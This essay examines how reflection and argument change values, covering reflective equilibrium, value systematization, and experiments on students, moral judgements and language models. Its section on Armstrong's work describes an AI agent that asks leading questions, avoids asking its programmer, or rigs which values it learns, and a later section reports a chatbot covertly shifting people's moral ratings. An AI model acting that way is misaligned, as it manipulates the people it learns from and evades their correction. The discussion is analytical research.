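Once he is in s1 or s2, hearing both arguments again will not move him out of it, however many times he hears them. Both are therefore fixed points of the same process, and which one he reaches depends only on the order in which he hears the arguments.

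He could instead hear both arguments before changing his mind, which might seem fairer. If he then acts on both, he gives up both values, and that state is stable too. Or, once he has reached s1, we could tell him that he would have ended up at s2 if he had heard B first. If this unsettles him, s1 isn't stable under the richer process. But he might just be glad that he heard A first.

Real arguments rarely remove a value so cleanly. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman which found that the order of presentation affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and that expertise didn't reduce the effect. These effects on particular judgements aren't evidence that order permanently changes what people value.

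### Stable fanatics

Stability under reflection doesn't show that someone's values are good. A man might sincerely judge that he ought to kill people at random, find principles that fit this judgment, and reject every argument against them. Critics of reflective equilibrium say that its results could be no more than a coherent fiction.

Defenders answer that a wide equilibrium requires much more than coherence. The man must consider every serious argument against killing and reconcile his view with what he knows about other people and himself. Most fanatics would probably fail this test. The woman in the sect might fail it as soon as she read her sister's letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a fanatic who passes to a creationist who follows scientific procedure but starts with beliefs so unreasonable that his findings are unreasonable too. Scanlon adds that we can grant that someone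 has reflected conscientiously without accepting that his principles are justified.

This answer defends the method, but it requires accepting that stability and correctness are different. Some philosophers think a person's correct values are simply the ones they would hold after ideal reflection. These philosophers have to say that a fully informed and stable fanatic has made no mistake by his own standards, though they can still want to stop him.

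Unstable values aren't always bad, either. If reading the novel would turn a generous woman into an egoist, her generosity is unstable under any process that includes reading it, but that doesn't show anything was wrong with her generosity.

### What systematic values leave out

Reflection often makes values simpler and more general. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, and thinks it happens because the values people start with don't cover every case. Someone may think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, wrong to push a man onto the tracks to save five, and morally irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. These judgements are hard to reconcile, and he needs something more general to decide between them. He may come to see his old rules as rough versions of a single principle, such as doing whatever saves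 the most lives.

This resembles Smith's argument that reasoning can support a general desire that unifies more particular ones, but Ngo's account makes it clearer what someone could lose. In one of Ngo's examples, an agent values the turning of a particular gear, which happens to drive a piston. Later it values the turning of whichever gear drives the piston, and it no longer minds if someone replaces the original with a copy. The new value is easier to apply, especially if the gear is wearing out and it is unclear when it stops being the same one, but the agent no longer cares about the particular gear it started with.

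It would be much worse for a father to go through the same change. Suppose he loves his two daughters and comes to see this love as an instance of caring about children's welfare. If the general value replaces his love, he should be willing to exchange his daughters for two slightly happier children. His values might then be stable, but only because he has lost the love for his daughters that made those values hard to systematize.

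One objection to Ngo's account is that nothing forces this replacement. If the father knows who his daughters are, and his love for them doesn't conflict with his other values, he can learn any number of general truths about children and still love his daughters as before. The agent with the gear may also have discovered what it already valued, rather than changed its values. And a preference for simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because having no values would be simplest.

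Ngo accepts that an agent doesn't need to systematize a value that is well defined and conflicts with nothing. But he thinks most human values concern complicated things, and that new knowledge tends to raise questions about them that nobody had considered. This is plausible and explains why people systematize at all, but it doesn't show that they should always let the general value prevail. The father could keep both values and accept that they will sometimes conflict.

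### Representing values that can change

If reflection can move people between states like these, a single fixed utility function will often misdescribe what they want. We could instead represent a person by her present values and a process for revising them. We would then represent Tomas by s0 and his responses to the two arguments. A similar description would fit a language model that rewrites its own instructions.

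Where the process has several endpoints, the model should keep them all. Suppose Tomas inherits some money while he is still at s0, and his two possible later selves would score his options out of 10 like this:

| Option | s1: loyalty | s2: impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| Buy his sister a house | 10 | 2 |
| Give everything to strangers | 1 | 10 |
| Divide the money | 7 | 7 |
| Burn it | 0 | 0 |

If we had simulated only one order of arguments, we would have told him either to buy the house or to give everything away. Keeping both endpoints shows that dividing the money would satisfy either self fairly well, and that burning it would be worst by both standards. The table doesn't prove that he should divide the money, but he can do so without first deciding which self is right.

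Tomas may also be able to choose his endpoint. If he wants to keep the money in the family, he can make sure he hears A first. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies this problem for systems that learn their values from people. Such a system might ask leading questions, or wait until someone is tired, to get the answer that suits it.

Armstrong's example is an agent that thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good and that causing deaths is good. It scores one point per cake if cakes are good, or one point per death if deaths are good. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is good. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because that has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for making the cake. If it asks, it will do whichever the programmer says is good.

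Suppose the agent uses its present, divided values to judge what it would do after asking. Half the time it would bake a cake, worth 0.5, and half the time it would cause deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. Causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judges each future by the values it would have learned there, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

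That isn't enough if the agent can already predict that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would then be worth only 1, while staying officially undecided would still have an expected value of 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the agent's average expectation of which values it will come to consider correct. If the agent knows that the answer will be "cake", it must already be certain that cake is good, so it gains nothing by not asking.

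The rule still leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which thing is easier to make. It will find out before it acts, and the easier thing has a 0.5 chance of being the good one, so it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it learns that the good thing is the harder one to make, it can expect only 1, so it would rather not know. Learning this doesn't make either cake or death more likely to be good overall, so it doesn't violate the rule. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on any fact, including facts about which thing is easier to make.

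Tomas would break the rule by choosing the order of the arguments. If he thinks he is equally likely to end up at s1 or s2, arranging to hear A first raises the chance of s1 from 50% to 100%. He could avoid rigging the result by tossing a coin to decide the order, but the result would still be arbitrary.

Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that follows the full rule, and offers a simpler design that makes an agent indifferent to changes in its utility function. When the function changes from u to v, the agent loses the score it expects under v and gains the score it would have expected if it had kept u. Suppose it expects 40 under u and 70 under v. After the change it expects 70 − 70 + 40 = 40, the same as before. If it had first made v easier to satisfy, so that it expected 200, the total would still be 200 − 200 + 40 = 40. The agent therefore has no reason to resist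 the change, hasten it or choose which new values it gets.

But an agent indifferent in this way has no reason to prepare for its later values either. It would sacrifice any amount of what it will value tomorrow for a tiny gain in what it values today. It may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents that lack one.

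## What experiments on people and language models show

Suppose a student stops buying hamburgers after a class on the ethics of eating meat. She may have started to care about animals for their own sake, or she may only have learned how much suffering goes into a hamburger. She may also be copying her classmates, or may just have wanted fewer hamburgers that month. An experimenter who only counts hamburger purchases can't tell which of these happened.

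To show that a terminal value changed, an experimenter would need a comparison group, because people's choices vary even when nobody tries to influence them. She would also need evidence of what people do, not only what they say. The hardest part is ruling out that a new belief explains the change, as it would if the student went back to hamburgers after learning that the cow had lived well and died painlessly. The salt experiment largely ruled this out for rats, but it is much harder to change what people want without also telling them something.

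### Students who study the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, tested whether a real class affects what students eat. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do but report eating it about as often.

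The experiment took place in 2017 in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 students. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered eating meat and the rest covered charity. The meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film. Students could not know in advance which topic their group would get. In the spring, the researchers gradually filled pairs of groups that met at the same hour, so that chance mostly determined which of the two a student joined. They couldn't do this in the autumn.

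They then obtained 13,642 campus purchase records for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The difference showed no sign of fading over the several weeks the records covered. The drop seems to have come from many students buying a little less meat, since hardly anyone became a vegetarian.

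Students in the experiment also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. In each group, 10% of those who used their vouchers chose a meal without meat or fish, so this part of the experiment found no effect. But only a third of the students used them, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel thought social influence had probably contributed most to the class's effect and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

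In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, used mostly non-vegetarian assistants and showed the film to only half of the groups. This time every student in the courses studied meat, and the researchers compared them with students from outside the courses who had neighbouring ID numbers. The share of all purchases that contained meat changed as follows:

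| | Before the class | After the class |
|---|---|---|
| Class with film | 30% | 21% |
| Class without film | 30% | 25% |
| Comparison students | 31% | 30% |

Purchases also fell by about as much among students whose teaching assistants ate meat as among those whose assistants didn't, so the effect probably doesn't depend on having a vegetarian teacher. It may not depend on the film either. But the fall without the film was only just statistically detectable, and it wasn't detectable among purchases of at least $4.99. Students could still have influenced one another. The records also covered only 113 of the students who took the class, and students weren't randomly assigned to take it.

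These are the best experiments on people discussed here, because the researchers measured real purchases and twice found a change that the comparison group didn't share. But the experiments don't show that anyone's terminal values changed. Rachels's argument combines facts about factory farms with a dislike of suffering that most readers already have, so a student could accept it and form only a derived preference for vegetarian food. Researchers could test this by offering students humanely raised meat, but the campus restaurants didn't advertise any, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know whether students would have chosen it.

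It isn't even clear that the students bought less meat because they changed their minds. In the first study, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. But the correlation between a student's opinion and the share of her purchases that contained meat was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Some students may have already thought that eating meat was wrong and decided to act on it only after the class. In that case, the class would have changed which desires they acted on rather than which desires they had.

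It is also unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante of 215 economics students, some of whom had a class on the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then roughly returned to its starting level by the end of the academic year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow their own students for a year or more, but the Covid pandemic prevented it. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that another nudge might reverse the effect. Fading is inconclusive evidence, but it is what we would expect if the class had made some facts vivid for a while.

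In the first study, the charity groups read a version of Singer's argument for giving that condemns spending on luxuries. Afterwards they were slightly less likely than the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries (an average of −0.33 compared with 0.04, on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have been reacting against the argument. Or they may have adopted Singer's broad idea of a luxury, which includes restaurant meals, so that agreeing would have meant giving up more. In that case, their answers changed because they understood the question differently, and their values may have stayed the same.

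### Asking the same question twice

Even without a class or an argument, people often answer the same moral question differently on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in details such as how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

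The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

Random variation in a person's answers can look like a change in values if an experimenter asks a question only once before and once after an experiment. Suppose a woman picks patient A 80% of the time and patient B 20% of the time, at random. If we ask her twice, there is a 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% chance that her answers will differ, even though her values haven't changed.

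Some of the variation had a pattern. For each session, Keswani and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact about the patients. Some people came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired and taking shortcuts, or because they were working out what mattered to them. Others kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave each one, and may have been answering haphazardly or reconsidering. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because people who took longer over their choices were, if anything, less consistent.

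Keswani and colleagues conclude that even a long record of someone's choices doesn't show why those choices changed. That seems right, and asking people for their reasons would help. But knowing exactly how much weight a person gives each factor wouldn't be enough to tell whether their values or their beliefs had changed. A man who stops counting past drinking against a patient may care less about personal responsibility, or he may have come to believe that alcoholism is an illness.

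### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The study of real conversations with Claude did not measure people's values before and after the conversations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did so in a laboratory. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly. For each one, they rated the behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. About two weeks later, forty-seven of them rated all eight again.

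In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the person's rating without revealing that it was doing so. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for strictness. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four conversations, which served as controls, it chatted about harmless topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. Among the 26 people who had ratings of every kind, the averages were:

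| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot urged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot urged leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages are more reliable than the paper's effect sizes, because the paper gives the largest effect size as 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

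A more serious problem is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how they would tend to move anyway, through regression to the mean. Suppose a woman's rating of the manager is equally likely to be 4, 6 or 8 on any given day. If she says 8 today, the chatbot will urge leniency, and her next rating will average 6 even if she ignores it. If she says 4, the chatbot will urge strictness, and her next rating will again average 6. Either way, the chatbot will seem to have persuaded her. The steady control average of 5.4 doesn't rule this out, because it combines high ratings that would tend to fall with low ratings that would tend to rise.

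Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed detectably right after the conversation, whereas the ratings that the chatbot had argued about did. This is good evidence that regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate shift. After two weeks, however, the high control ratings had fallen, as we would expect from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had pushed down stayed roughly where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if high ratings fall over two weeks without any persuasion, part of the drop from 7.49 to 6.97 would have happened anyway. We would have to compare the change from first to last rating in both groups to isolate the lasting effect.

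People in the control condition never discussed the events they were rating, so the results also have another possible explanation. Even a neutral conversation about the manager might have led people to moderate an extreme first reaction.

Even if the chatbot did persuade people and the effect lasted, their values might not have changed. It was told to argue for strictness by raising points such as foreseeable harm, and for leniency by raising points such as the pressure a person was under. Someone who comes to think that the manager was under pressure has changed her view of a one-sentence story, but she may still judge favouritism by the same standard. People's views about punishment also moved much less, which counts against a deep change. The punishments they recommended didn't change detectably when the chatbot urged leniency, and when it urged strictness, they rose detectably only at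 the two-week follow-up.

A better test would use cases the chatbot never mentioned. If a woman has come to care less about fairness at work, she should also be more lenient toward a professor who gives his nephew a high mark. Teng and colleagues could also have told participants afterwards what the chatbot had been trying to do. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they were unaware of the persuasion. But someone can notice an attempt to persuade her without finding it especially convincing.

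### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Researchers can copy a language model, change one thing in one copy, and give both copies the same question, which they can't do with a person. It is debatable whether language models want anything for its own sake, but researchers can still test whether a model's choices stay the same and whether they fit what it writes about its values.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it and went on to the next draft or stopped. Stroganov set no goal in a third of the 54 runs, told the model to make itself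 happier in another third, and told it to make itself better in the rest.

The two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few rewrites. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine, and Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue to 101 rewrites. All six models' prompts kept listing honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, even in very long runs, but other content changed. When Stroganov told GPT-4o to make itself happier, its early prompts described an AI that has no emotions in the human sense, but by the tenth rewrite they no longer mentioned being an AI.

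A model that stops rewriting its instructions has reached something like a fixed point of reflection, but only for their text. Stroganov notes that he measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. To check whether rewriting improved the models' answers, he had five of them answer some of their own test questions under an old prompt and its replacement. Each model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. GPT-4o's choice depended on the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, so it showed no reliable preference for either prompt. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the old prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from the new one in only 3.

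So GPT-4o could keep replacing much of the wording of its instructions without a detectable effect on the quality of its answers. Finding out whether it became more or less honest would require a test of honesty.

It also isn't surprising that the same values kept coming back, since the same model wrote every version. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine how it responds. The repetition suggests that the model has stable ideas about what the prompt should say, but we would have to observe its behavior to find out whether it acts on those values.

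### Decisive but pliable

Training does change a model's weights, so it could change more than what the model writes about itself. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma-4 to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in each. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, each from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the ones it judged better.

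The researchers compared the model before and after training on questions that it hadn't trained on:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

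After training, the model still sided with the husband when he described a quarrel and with the wife when she did, almost as often as before. A person with convictions about the quarrel wouldn't do this, so the first two rows aren't enough to show that the model had acquired firmer moral convictions. It had also become slightly easier to lead with a slanted question and slightly worse at fables.

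De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a style of speech, not an ethical doctrine. It used "must" and "should" more and "because" less, and its use of Kantian terms even declined when they told it to argue as a Kantian. They also found that putting four well-chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt cut the rate at which it changed its verdict to 2.1% without altering its weights, but made it much more likely to accept the user's framing.

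This is some evidence that practice in arguing does not by itself improve someone's values. But the model judged its own arguments, so the same flaws in reasoning that produced a bad argument could also have led it to approve that argument. The model was also small, and a larger one might learn more from the same training.

### Whether a model has preferences to change

We can't say that a model's preferences have changed unless it had some to begin with. Suppose a model picks saving ten whales over funding a museum. If it also prefers saving a hundred whales to saving ten, it should pick the hundred whales over the museum. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models are coherent in this way. It was a response to Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who argued that language models have coherent values and that these become more coherent as models get larger.

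Ajayi and colleagues used 100 ladders of seven statements, in which each statement was meant to be better than the one before. They had models choose between each ladder statement and 30 other statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model passed if the proportion of times it chose the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, three sizes of GPT-5.4, and several models with downloadable weights, including GLM-4.5, Nemotron-3-Super, Llama 3.1 and two from Mistral. They tested some models both with and without the option to reason before answering, which made 16 versions in all. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

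On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had received only the first stage of training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, models picked the better one 97% of the time, so the ladders themselves didn't cause the failures.

A model fails this test if it chooses one step 50% of the time and the next 48% of the time, even if its rate otherwise rises steadily, as the rates generally did. But a model passes if it rejects all seven steps every time, even though improving the statement then makes no difference. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices varied unusually little from step to step. It had also written the ladders, although another model checked them.

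Larger models weren't always more coherent. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 scored higher than the full-sized one, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the full-sized model's score from 41.3% to 58.6% and the smallest one's from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores also depended on the subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom.

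Ajayi and colleagues didn't try to change any model's values, but their results suggest what evidence we should require for a claim that training has done so. If a model may turn down saving a hundred whales after choosing to save ten, then a single reversed choice after training is weak evidence of a new value. If training had made the model value whales more, it should choose them more often for most of the numbers offered and against many different alternatives. And if it values whales for their own sake, it should still choose them when told that saving them would benefit nobody else.
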